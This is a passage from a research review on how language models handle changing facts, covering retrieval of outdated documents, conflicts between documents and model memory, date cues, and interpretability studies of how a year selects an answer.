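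Preferring the newer of two equally relevant passages isn't always a mistake, and Fang and colleagues don't separate questions about facts that change from questions about stable ones.

Their result is compatible with FRESCO's, because a model that always responds weakly to dates would sometimes miss an update and sometimes favor a newer passage without good reason.

### Good judgment or a shallow cue

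Researchers can test whether a model understands what a date means by changing a date that a careful reader would ignore. Oh and colleagues changed collection dates, the days on which software fetched each page. As described in the first section, five open-weight models did far worse when the older revision's collection date matched the date in the question.

Further tests by the same researchers ruled out several other explanations. Telling the models not to choose by collection time still left losses of 37.9 to 50.8 percentage points, so the models hadn't simply misunderstood what the date meant. Explaining that both texts were archived revisions didn't help either. The effect remained when the question gave its date as "January 16, 2025" and the collection dates stayed in number format, which ruled out matching of identical strings. The losses were even larger with invented organizations,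 at 92.2 to 95.7 points, even though the models had no remembered answers to fall back on.

The models used the date stamp largely as a shallow cue. They favored a document with a date equal or close to the one in the question, whatever that date recorded. They weren't simply following the newest or the oldest collection date, because when both collection dates were months after the date in the question, swapping them lowered scores by at most 2.7 points on questions about the later state.

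Reasoning before answering can help. It reduced the loss for Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but another reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 51.8. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were barely affected on real pages, also answered every question about the invented organizations correctly at high effort. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mostly because it gave longer answers that didn't match the expected wording, though all but one of them still included the current value. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 always reason to some extent, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning or some other difference protects them.

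### Filtering by date

Removing old documents before the model sees them would make the cue unnecessary, but it's hard to filter them out without also losing current ones. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older pages in their search engine, the share of questions with an outdated version among the first five results fell from 88 to 50 percent. The share with the current version also fell, from 87 to 70 percent, presumably because newer pages on other subjects moved up.

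Methods that selected passages from these results had the same problem. Ordinary selection by similarity found the current passage for 73 percent of questions and an outdated one for 55 percent. TempRALM reduced these figures to 47 and 24 percent, and MRAG reduced them to 32 and 6 percent. MRAG removed nearly all the outdated passages but left the model without the answer to most questions.

Filtering works better when documents state when they are valid. Xu combined similarity with a document's dates, the reliability of its source and its links to other documents. On invented company policies, the top result was right for 62 percent of questions, up from 31 percent, and outdated answers fell from 35 to 13.3 percent. The whole test had only 138 questions, and Xu generated the data, so the figures are weak evidence about messier collections.

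### Searching within a version

Software manuals and laws come in labeled versions, which makes a stricter filter possible. Stuhlmann and colleagues' system labels every passage with its document and version. A language model then works out which document and version a question is about, and the system searches only there. This avoids the PyTorch problem because the search excludes pages for later versions.

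GPT-5.4 mini correctly answered 40.5 percent of 869 questions about software with ordinary retrieval and 85.5 percent with this filter. It reached 94.4 percent with the full system, which also compares each version with the next in advance and stores a description of every change. These descriptions mainly help with questions such as "When was this feature added?", which a single page often can't answer because it shows that the feature exists in one version, but not that it was missing from the version before.

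On 547 questions about amended British laws, the full system raised accuracy from 24.5 to 74.8 percent. These gains would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that plain retrieval handles badly. For example, about a sixth of the software questions are about which versions exist.

Release dates can't always replace version numbers. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. Someone who uses version 3.8 needs the manual for that version, however old it is.

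The approach depends on knowing which documents are versions of the same text. Two newspaper articles that name different popes are separate texts, so a system has to work out from their content that one pope may have replaced the other.

### Detecting the kind of conflict first

Preferring the newest source is right for only some disagreements, so *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies a disagreement before resolving it. A small classifier compares each pair of retrieved documents and passes uncertain cases to a language model. If the documents describe different periods, as with vitamin D guidelines from 2010 and 2020, the system prefers the newer one. If they express different opinions, it presents both. For other factual contradictions, it weighs several criteria, including the authority of the source.

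They tested this on 500 questions. For most of them, GPT-4o had inserted a conflict into the documents. Standard retrieval produced correct answers 53.4 percent of the time, and the full system 71.4 percent. A single prompt telling the model to identify and reason through any conflicts reached 65.3 percent, which means much of the gain doesn't require a separate system. When the researchers removed the classification step and treated every conflict as factual, the full system's accuracy fell to 63.5 percent.

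On the 125 questions where documents from different periods conflicted, the system was right 72.1 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues don't give the standard method's score on these questions, so it's unclear how much classification helps with outdated documents in particular. The classifier correctly identified the kind of conflict, or the absence of one, in 74.3 percent of cases.

All of these methods need some sign of which document is newer. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when documents have no date labels. Each question was about an invented company and came with one current document and others that were outdated, false or irrelevant. The outdated documents read as if they were current, though some mentioned dates in the text. With five documents per question, three small models answered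 11 to 18 percent of questions correctly, below the 20 percent they would get by copying the answer from a document picked at random.

The researchers' own method raised this to between 17 and 21 percent. It has the model estimate whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and how confidently the model can continue its answer from that document. It then favors words that the most promising document supports over words that the least promising one supports. This should help the model ignore irrelevant documents, but an outdated document usually also contains enough information to answer the question.

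## A document against the model's memory

When a prompt contains only one document, the model can check it only against its parametric memory. If the two conflict, the document may be newer than the memory, but it may also be older or false.

Early experiments suggested that models tend to give the answers they learned in training, even when a passage contradicts them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in question-answering passages with other names. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guarded the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. On a set of news questions, models still gave the learned answer up to 75 percent of the time. This may not be a fault, since a careful reader would also distrust the passage about Mary Quant.

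In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models unaltered passages and tested them only on questions they had answered wrongly from memory. In one example, a model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage gave the right answer, cholera. Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. Llama-2 7B switched to the right answer 77 percent of the time, and most of its remaining answers were different wrong answers. Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage also mentioned it. This could matter for news of a change, because an article about a new officeholder usually names the old one too.

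All of these passages were true, so a model that always answered from the passage would have done well. Researchers also need false documents to test whether models can distinguish an update from an error.

### Four combinations of fact and document

Wallat and colleagues used Wikidata to build a dataset with both kinds of document. They report 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 (their breakdown by type adds up to 2,350) and about as many stable ones. About three quarters of the changes concern sports teams, positions or awards. For each fact, a language model wrote one short paragraph with the true answer, paraphrased from Wikipedia, and another with a plausible false answer.

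The table shows the four combinations for the baseball player Juan Soto, who joined the New York Mets in 2025, and how a model that accounted for mutability would respond to each.

| Question | True document | False document |
|---|---|---|
| Which team does he play for? | New York Mets. Accept, because players change teams. | Chicago White Sox. Mutability gives no reason to reject this, so the model needs other evidence. |
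| Where was he born? | Santo Domingo. Memory and document agree. | Havana. Reject, because birthplaces don't change. |

The researchers concentrated on the Mets and Havana cases, reasoning that memory and document agree in the other two. They do agree in the Santo Domingo case, but not in the White Sox case. A model trained before 2025 has an earlier team in memory, which the false White Sox claim contradicts just as the true Mets claim does. The White Sox case is also needed to test whether a model distinguishes true updates from false ones or accepts any update.

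The prompt instructed models to judge whether the document was trustworthy rather than follow it by default. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | True update | False update | False claim about a stable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
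| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2 | 88.9 | 94.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 44.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

Most models followed most documents, true or false, whatever the fact. Six of the eight models accepted false updates more often than true ones, probably more because of how the paragraphs were written than because of the models. The false paragraphs had to include convincing details and avoid hedging, while the true ones had to stay close to Wikipedia. Some questions also have several right answers, since a person who wins an award in 2025 keeps any earlier ones.

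A model can reject the false answer Havana only if it remembers the correct one, Santo Domingo. Without a document, the models got between 34 and 57 percent of the stable facts right. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 43 percent of false claims about stable facts it had known and 77 percent of the others. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 38 and 75 percent. The gap was smaller for Gemma-3-4B, at 91 and 97 percent. Wallat and colleagues report that knowing the answer beforehand had little effect on whether a model accepted the document, which is true of Gemma-3-4B but not of the two GPT-OSS models.

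### Where the reasoning stops

Six of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another model checked whether this reasoning gave the fact's changeability as a reason to accept or reject the document. On stable facts, it did so in at most 1.3 percent of cases. On changed facts, the share ranged from about 3 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 35 percent for OLMo-3-7B.

For two of the models, the researchers also checked each of the three steps described in the first section, using 1,000 pieces of reasoning per column. The figures are percentages.

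| Step | Qwen-3-8B, false stable claim | Qwen-3-8B, true update | GPT-OSS-120B, false stable claim | GPT-OSS-120B, true update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that memory and document conflict | 17 | 10 | 42 | 20 |
| Recognized whether the fact can change | 17 | 29 | 79 | 91 |
| Used this to accept or reject the document | 3 | 25 | 4 | 63 |

Qwen-3-8B rarely detected a conflict, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 42 and 20 percent of cases. Wallat and colleagues consider conflict detection largely solved for GPT-OSS-120B, which seems generous given those rates. However, they chose half of the stable questions from those the model got wrong without a document, so it may have detected many of the conflicts it could have. On the updates, the models may often have remembered nothing about the person, which would leave no conflict to detect. In one printed example, GPT-OSS-20B considers whether the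 footballer Adriano Grimaldi plays for 1. FC Nürnberg and finds no other information about him in memory.

GPT-OSS-120B more often failed to use what it had recognized. The gap was largest for stable facts, where it recognized whether the fact could change in 79 percent of cases but used this in only 4 percent. One possible reason is that a fact's stability isn't always a reason to doubt a document. Birthplaces don't change, so a document's age is no reason to doubt what it says about one. A model has grounds to reject Havana only when it combines that stability with its own memory of the birthplace.

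For true updates, GPT-OSS-120B acted on its recognition much more often, in 63 percent of cases. But this figure probably comes from runs where the prompt asked the model to consider change. In the full experiment, the share was 61 percent with that prompt and 20 percent with the ordinary one.

### Asking the model to consider change

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. The first stated today's date and the model's training cutoff. The second also asked the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. The table shows how much the two together raised the share of documents each model followed, in percentage points.

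| Model | True update | False update | False claim about a stable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | +4.9 | +5.7 | +5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.7 | −5.5 | −2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +6.6 | +6.5 | −1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +20.1 | +24.2 | +4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +10.8 | +13.5 | −0.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B went from 51.5 to 71.6 percent correct on true updates when asked about change, and 12.3 points of that gain came from stating the dates alone. Wallat and colleagues conclude that asking about change doesn't improve accuracy, which is too pessimistic for true updates but right for stable facts, where no model became much better at rejecting false claims.

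The longer prompt also made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to accept false updates. It accepted 68.9 percent of them, compared with 44.7 percent with the ordinary prompt, because it had become more likely to accept any reported change. Knowing that a fact can change isn't enough to determine whether the Mets or the White Sox is the right answer. The longer prompt is therefore useful with reliable documents but risky with unreliable ones.

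The same results are evidence against another of the paper's conclusions, that a model's judgment about whether a fact can change rarely affects its final answer. In Qwen-3-8B and both GPT-OSS models, the longer prompt increased acceptance of claimed changes much more than acceptance of claims about stable facts. These models treated the two kinds of fact differently once the prompt drew attention to the difference.

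### Are changing facts easier to overwrite?

The dispute mentioned in the first section is about whether models treat the two kinds of fact differently without such a prompt. Fierro and colleagues told models to imagine that a fact was different and then had them complete a sentence about it. Five of the six models adopted the new answer more often for changeable facts than for stable facts with a single answer. A linear probe could also tell changeable from stable facts with 74 to 89 percent accuracy on types of fact it had not seen in training, compared with 60 to 64 percent for a classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates.

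In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They sampled several answers with and without a Wikipedia passage, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much the passage shifted the probabilities.

The table shows Dey and colleagues' results for Llama 2 Chat on both measures and both datasets. A higher number means the fact was easier to overwrite.

| Data | Measure | Changing facts | Stable facts |
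|---|---|---|---|
| Fierro and colleagues | New answer adopted | 52.4% | 38.7% |
| Fierro and colleagues | Shift in probabilities | 7.12 | 5.95 |
| Marjanović and colleagues | New answer adopted | 26.6% | 44.3% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Shift in probabilities | 6.61 | 6.86 |

For this model, the result depends on the data, not the measure. The other models mostly show the same pattern, but on the data from Marjanović and colleagues, one of four models adopted new answers about equally often for both kinds of fact.

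The two datasets define a changing fact differently. Fierro and colleagues selected types of fact that change, such as who holds an office. Marjanović and colleagues counted a fact as changing if its Wikidata entry had been edited more than once. Of their 2,495 changing facts, 1,369 had exactly two edits, which could easily be corrections or changes of wording. Some were about things that can't change, such as who directed a film. The data from Fierro and colleagues are therefore better evidence on this question. They suggest that changing facts are somewhat easier to overwrite, at least in the models of about 7 billion parameters that both studies used.

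Dey and colleagues also tested three sizes of Gemma 3 on these data. The 4-billion-parameter model adopted new answers for 47.4 percent of changing facts and 37.7 percent of stable ones. Dey and colleagues describe the pattern as reversed for the smallest and largest models, but those differences were only 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points, so "no difference" is more accurate.

### When the document is outdated

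A document can also be older than what the model remembers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed this advice. The researchers first asked each question without a document, then added one line giving a year and the old recommendation, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong.

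The wording around that line made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of correct medical answers that became wrong, out of about 50 per model.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with its year | 37 | 30 |
| Document labeled "most current" | 61 | 34 |
| Document with its year, and an instruction to follow it over memory | 75 | 66 |
| Label and instruction together | 76 | 66 |

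The highest rates in the study, such as 91 percent for Llama-3.1-70B in medicine, come from the last of these prompts. A model that abandons its answer under that prompt is doing what the user asked, although the label is false. The first row is a better guide to ordinary retrieval. With a similar prompt outside medicine, Llama-3.1-8B lost 15 to 17 percent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 29 to 44 percent.

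A stronger model wasn't necessarily less likely to switch to an outdated answer. GPT-5.5 knew at least 92 percent of the answers in every field, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, compared with 16 of 79 across the other three fields. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt they used for GPT-5.5, so it's unclear how much of the medical result is due to an instruction to follow the document.

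When the prompt included both the label and the instruction, six open models almost always followed a current document. The document corrected 97 to 100 percent of their wrong medical answers and made none of their right answers wrong. The same tendency to follow documents therefore helps when a model's memory is outdated but causes errors when its memory is newer than the document.

### Publication dates and expiry dates

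A publication date alone doesn't show when a recommendation stopped applying. To test whether models could work this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversed recommendations with known end dates and showed models each one twice, with the question dated before the reversal in one prompt and after it in the other. Some prompts also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying.

The table gives the share of old answers before the reversal minus the share after it, in percentage points. A model that always switched at the right time would score 100, and one that ignored the date would score zero.

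| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With an end date, the two large models switched almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues take the poor results in the first column to mean that models have the temporal information but don't use it. But the prompt in that column leaves out when the guidance changed, so a model would have to remember the date, which is much harder than remembering the current guidance. Even so, a database of guidelines should record when each one stopped applying, because a model can compare two dates more reliably than it can recall when a rule changed.

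Filtering outdated documents before the model reads them helped less. Ranking documents by both relevance and recency lowered the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, in one comparison from 64 to 54 percent. With wrong dates, the method never ranked the current document first. In a simpler test with correct dates, a rule that used recency reduced GPT-4o's overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none. Like the search methods in the previous section, such a rule depends on accurate dates.

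### Inside the model

The *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, shows roughly where in the model an outdated document takes effect. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding the old recommendation barely changed the preference between the two answers in the first half of the layers, then shifted it strongly toward the old answer in the second half. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that answers similarly separated in the later layers of several model families when a prompt contradicted a remembered capital city.

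But this doesn't explain the errors. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to follow the document, the number of errors doubled, while the shift in the late layers stayed nearly the same size. They also used activation patching to copy activations at the last word from a run without the document into one with it. This made Qwen prefer the current answer in only 1 of 39 cases, and Llama in only 2 of 37.

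They also studied how the large models succeed. For each model, they took 20 prompts on which it preferred the right answer both before and after the reversal. Copying the first-layer activations for the question's date from one version to the other reversed the preference almost completely, as expected, since doing this so early in the network amounts to changing the date in the prompt. The date's effect on the last word reached 75 percent of its full strength by layer 39 in Llama-3.1-70B and 80 percent by layer 63 in Qwen2.5-72B, and attention accounted for most of the effect when it first appeared. The attention heads involved also helped the models compare two ordinary dates, or a number with a threshold, so the models seem to handle expiry dates with a general mechanism for comparing quantities.

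### What else tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on prompts containing a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a query about the same fact. The models' memory is right in these cases, so the experiments measure how well models resist errors, not how readily they accept updates.

Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of such answers. This is partly because small models have memorized fewer facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt. The pattern also varied by model family, and for company headquarters, larger Pythia models relied on memory less than smaller ones.

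Training text mentions some facts more often than others, such as facts about France more than facts about Tuvalu, and this also affects whether a model answers from memory or from the document. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the remembered capital clearly more often when the country's name was common in ordinary text. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much text may have learned even the rarer facts well, or that their estimate of frequency doesn't match its training data.

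Training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

The wording of the prompt could outweigh all of these factors. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt continued with a plain question, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Adding a fluent passage that supported the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it, by a median of 19 points. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the claim and the question, raised acceptance from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 points in a small Ministral model. The models received plain text without chat formatting,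 so assistants may be less erratic in normal use. Still, a rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how a model weighs documents against memory in general.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that models that process both text and images tend to follow the prompt when it names its subject in text, but rely on memory when it shows the subject in an image. They attribute this to the extra processing needed to identify what is in the image, which leaves the model too little time to suppress its usual recall of stored facts. Having the models write out their reasoning didn't appear to close the gap.

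## Two officeholders stored in one model

An intra-memory conflict can arise when a model has learned both an officeholder and the successor. A model that answers a closed-book question with the earlier name may not have this conflict, because it may never have learned the later name. In that case, someone has to supply it. If the model has learned both names but ranks the old one higher, a better question might be enough to get the later one.

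Adding a date to the question can show whether a model that names a former officeholder has also stored the successor. A model that gives Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France may switch to François Hollande when the question begins "As of 2013". The date doesn't include Hollande's name, so the name must have come from the model's weights.

### Defining the conflict

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this a *parametric temporal conflict*. A model has one over a question *q* if

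P(old | *q*) > P(new | *q*) and P(new | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(old | *q*, *c*),

where *c* is a date cue. In words, the earlier holder is more probable without the date, and the later holder is much more probable with it. The study's counts are more lenient than this definition, because any lead for the later holder is enough.

The researchers used Wikidata records of 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They included a handover only if the earlier holder had served at least 180 days and the successor's term began within 60 days of the end of the earlier term. They checked every record with automatic rules but had not finished a planned manual check of 200.

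The four models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the two names, rather than having it write an answer. They did this after the questions "Who is the head of state of France?" and "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" They averaged the log probability over each name's tokens so that long names had no disadvantage.

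The dated version is always about a past time within the later holder's term, so the later holder is the right answer. The later holder isn't always the current one, though. The records include the handover from Sarkozy to Hollande, but Emmanuel Macron has been president since 2017, so neither name correctly answers the question without a date.

A model can't store two conflicting officeholders if it never learned about the successor. The researchers therefore kept a record only if the later name's average log-probability after the dated question was at least −3, or about 5 percent per token. This is a weak test of knowledge, because the rest of a name is often easy to guess from its beginning. Suppose a model gives the first token of a six-token name a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the others one half. The average log-probability is −2.1, so the name passes, although the model would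 produce it only about three times in a million.

### What the percentages refer to

The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all 8,746 records. The last is a percentage of the records that passed the filter.

| Model | Old holder ahead, no date | Old holder ahead, with date | Passed the filter | Conflicts among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 52.5 | 28.2 | 4.1 |
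| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0 | 50.3 | 64.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 49.5 | 66.1 | 10.3 |

A model that knew nothing about either person would put the earlier holder ahead about half the time. The figures in the first column are barely above half, so they are poor evidence that models generally prefer old facts. Many of the posts are obscure, such as the heads of government of places called Fântânele. That name is so common in Romania that the researchers had to group the records that shared it.

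Adding a date changed little overall. In Llama, it moved the later holder ahead of the earlier one in 7.3 percent of all records and did the opposite in about 2.8 percent. Among the records where a model had put the earlier holder ahead, the date reversed the order in about one in seven for Llama and about one in 22 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The abstract's much more impressive figure, that a date recovers the newer answer in 61 to 81 percent of conflict cases, measures how well the effect survives rewording. The researchers first selected cases in which a date had already put the later holder ahead. They then put "In 2013:" in front of the ordinary question and counted how often this second wording also worked. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a date brings out a newer fact.

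So a model can store the newer name and still put the older one ahead, but the study doesn't show that this is the usual reason for an outdated answer. In most cases where the older name was ahead, the model may not have stored the newer one. The filter doesn't rule this out. At least 20 percent of all records passed Llama's filter and had the earlier holder ahead without a date, yet conflicts make up only 6.8 percent. In the remaining 13 percent or more, the earlier holder stayed ahead even with a date from the later holder's term. Either the filter let through names that Llama hadn't stored, or a date is often too weak a cue.

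Conflicts were most common for heads of state, occurring in 23.5 percent of those records in Llama. This makes sense because a model must have learned about both people for a conflict to occur, and training text mentions presidents more often than mayors.

The models mostly had conflicts over different facts. Only six records were conflicts for all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193, while the two Qwen models shared 38 despite having the same architecture and training data. Hossain and colleagues suggest that model family matters less than how recent the training data are. However, Mistral and Llama had more conflicts overall. If conflicts fell on records at random, these two models would share about 38 and the Qwen models about eight. Both pairs actually shared about five times as many, so the comparison doesn't favor either explanation.

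### Moving the model toward the newer name

The researchers used activation patching to find where the date takes effect. They copied the activation at the last token of the dated prompt into the undated one, one layer at a time. Patching had almost no effect in the first 60 percent of the layers. In the best layer, it put the later holder ahead in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts. This comes close to copying the answer, as in the late layers of Guo and colleagues' overwriting experiment, because the dated run favored the later holder by design and Llama's best layer is its last.

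*Steering* is a harder test because it doesn't copy anything from the same question. The researchers averaged the difference between dated and undated activations over many conflicts, then added a multiple of this average to the activation of an undated prompt. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. The table compares both interventions with two changes to the prompt, showing the percentage of conflicts in which the later holder ranked above the earlier one.

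| Model | Conflicts | Date in front | Told to give the current fact | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61 | 42 | 52 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 248 | 78 | 28 | 62 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79 | 15 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 81 | 19 | 38 | 31 |

Steering reversed clearly more conflicts than the random vector in the Qwen models, but only 5 percentage points more in Mistral and 7 in Llama. The evidence that one particular direction carries the preference is therefore much weaker for those two models. The random vector reversed 18 to 31 percent of conflicts, so the two names must often have been nearly tied.

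In Mistral and Llama, the steering vector worked better in an early layer, where patching had almost no effect. So the researchers claim that the direction matters, but do not claim that the preference is located in a particular layer.

Giving the model a date worked much better than telling it to answer with the most up-to-date fact. But this comparison is biased toward the date, because the researchers had selected the cases by whether a date worked.

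They also let the models write freely on 229 of the conflicts. The models mostly gave definitions, such as that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the president. Without a date, they named the earlier holder in 0 to 10 percent of cases and the later one in 0 to 21 percent. Qwen2.5-7B named the later holder in 21 percent of cases without the date and 15 percent with it. A small lead for one of two names is evidently a poor guide to what a base model will write, and an even poorer guide to what an assistant will tell a user.

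### Larger models and written answers

In *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested written answers from 12 models, most of them larger. They drew their questions from announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how many of Amazon's cloud regions support the search service Kendra, a number that rose from four to five and then seven. The correct answer for each model is the latest one published before its training cutoff.

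A control set asks about facts from the same sources that hadn't changed. The table shows percentages for the Amazon questions.

| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Correct on control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 43 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 27 | 50 | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19 | 48 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 | 37 | 19 |

The largest gap between changing and unchanging facts was 31 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku on the outbreak reports. The control questions came from different documents and may have been easier for other reasons. But the high share of outdated answers suggests that most of these models had learned about the subject and gave an earlier version of the fact.

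To test whether the models had also learned the latest version, the researchers made each question multiple-choice. After giving an outdated answer in their own words, models picked the current option 45 percent of the time for Amazon, 41 percent for Microsoft and 32 percent for the outbreak reports. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had the newer information but failed to recall it. That is probably true of some cases, but random guessing among four options would be right 25 percent of the time. A model can also use general knowledge to choose. Cloud services tend to expand, so the largest number of regions is a good guess even without knowing anything about Kendra.

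GPT-4.1-mini also did worse on Amazon questions when the wrong options included formerly correct answers, scoring 48 percent compared with 63 percent on the full set.

These questions are a fairer test of date cues because nobody selected them by whether a date helps. The researchers added a "current date" from before each model's cutoff. The changes in accuracy ranged from −4.5 to +4.7 points and averaged only +0.9 across all models and sources. Spelling out the product, the topic and the exact attribute raised accuracy by up to 11 points, so some failures came from unclear questions. Adding a date takes little effort and occasionally brings out a newer fact, but it can't replace a search.

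### Does the more frequent answer win?

Models may give outdated answers because they learn the version they read most often. Suppose training text ends in December 2025 and names the reigning pope equally often every month. Francis was pope for about 145 months and Leo XIV for fewer than eight by then, so Leo accounts for about 5 percent of their combined mentions. A model that reproduced these frequencies without regard to dates would almost always answer "Francis".

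If this is right, conflicts should be most common for fairly recent handovers. After an old handover, the training text has had time to mention the successor as often as the predecessor, and after a very recent one, the model may not know the successor. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in their three larger models, with a peak for handovers in 2020 and 2021. But they had no counts of how often the training text mentioned each person, and they call their test of the hypothesis indirect.

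Other findings are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), base models completed sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They gave the current answer for 4 percent of the prompts and a formerly correct one for 81 percent. The older answers may well have appeared more often in the training data, but a model that completes text as if it were an earlier year would make the same mistakes.

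*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models also did worse on French trivia about recent decades than on historical or timeless questions. The paper suggests that this is because older facts recur more often in encyclopedias and teaching materials. But a recent event that appears less often in the training data is harder to recall even when no older answer competes with it.

The capital-city experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues come closer to testing the hypothesis, since many models were more likely to keep giving the capital they had learned in training when the country's name was common. But the experiments measured how often text mentions the country, and the hypothesis is about how often text gives each of two competing answers. None of these studies tested it directly, either by counting both names in a public training corpus or by training several models on text that differs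 only in the ratio of one name to the other.

### How a year selects an answer

Models have clearly stored several versions of some facts. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave models unfinished sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right continuation is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They kept a fact only if a model produced the right answer for at least two years with different answers. Producing the names is stronger evidence than ranking two given names, but because the study kept only facts that passed this test, it can't show how common such facts are.

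The researchers blocked attention to the year from different parts of the sentence in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the year influenced the answer in two main ways.

In the early and middle layers, attention carries the year to the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo". The researchers tested this by copying the activation at the name's last token from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. In such tests, the answer for the copied year (here Real Madrid) became more probable and the answer for the other year (Juventus) less probable. Answers from any other years barely changed on average. The effect was mostly specific to the person. A general shift, estimated from how the year changes the activations of other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of the effect.

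From the middle layers onward, the final word also receives the year directly. The multilayer perceptrons in the upper layers then turn it into a preference for one answer. Transferring only this direct signal from one prompt to the other closed 37 to 49 percent of the gap between the two answers. When the researchers froze the perceptrons at the final word, the same transfer closed at most 1 percent of the gap.

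The two effects are roughly additive, and most questions involve both. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for political and other offices, but only 20 to 46 percent for sports teams.

Because these models process text from left to right, information about the year can reach the name only if the year comes first. "As of 2025, who is the pope?" allows this, while "Who is the pope as of 2025?" leaves only the direct route. It is still unclear whether the first wording gives better answers. Niwa and colleagues always put the year first because it is hard to move in English without making the sentence unusual.

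### Outdated or invented

When an office changes hands after the training cutoff, the model lacks the new holder's name and may give an earlier holder or invent one. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts and a dated list of holders for each fact.

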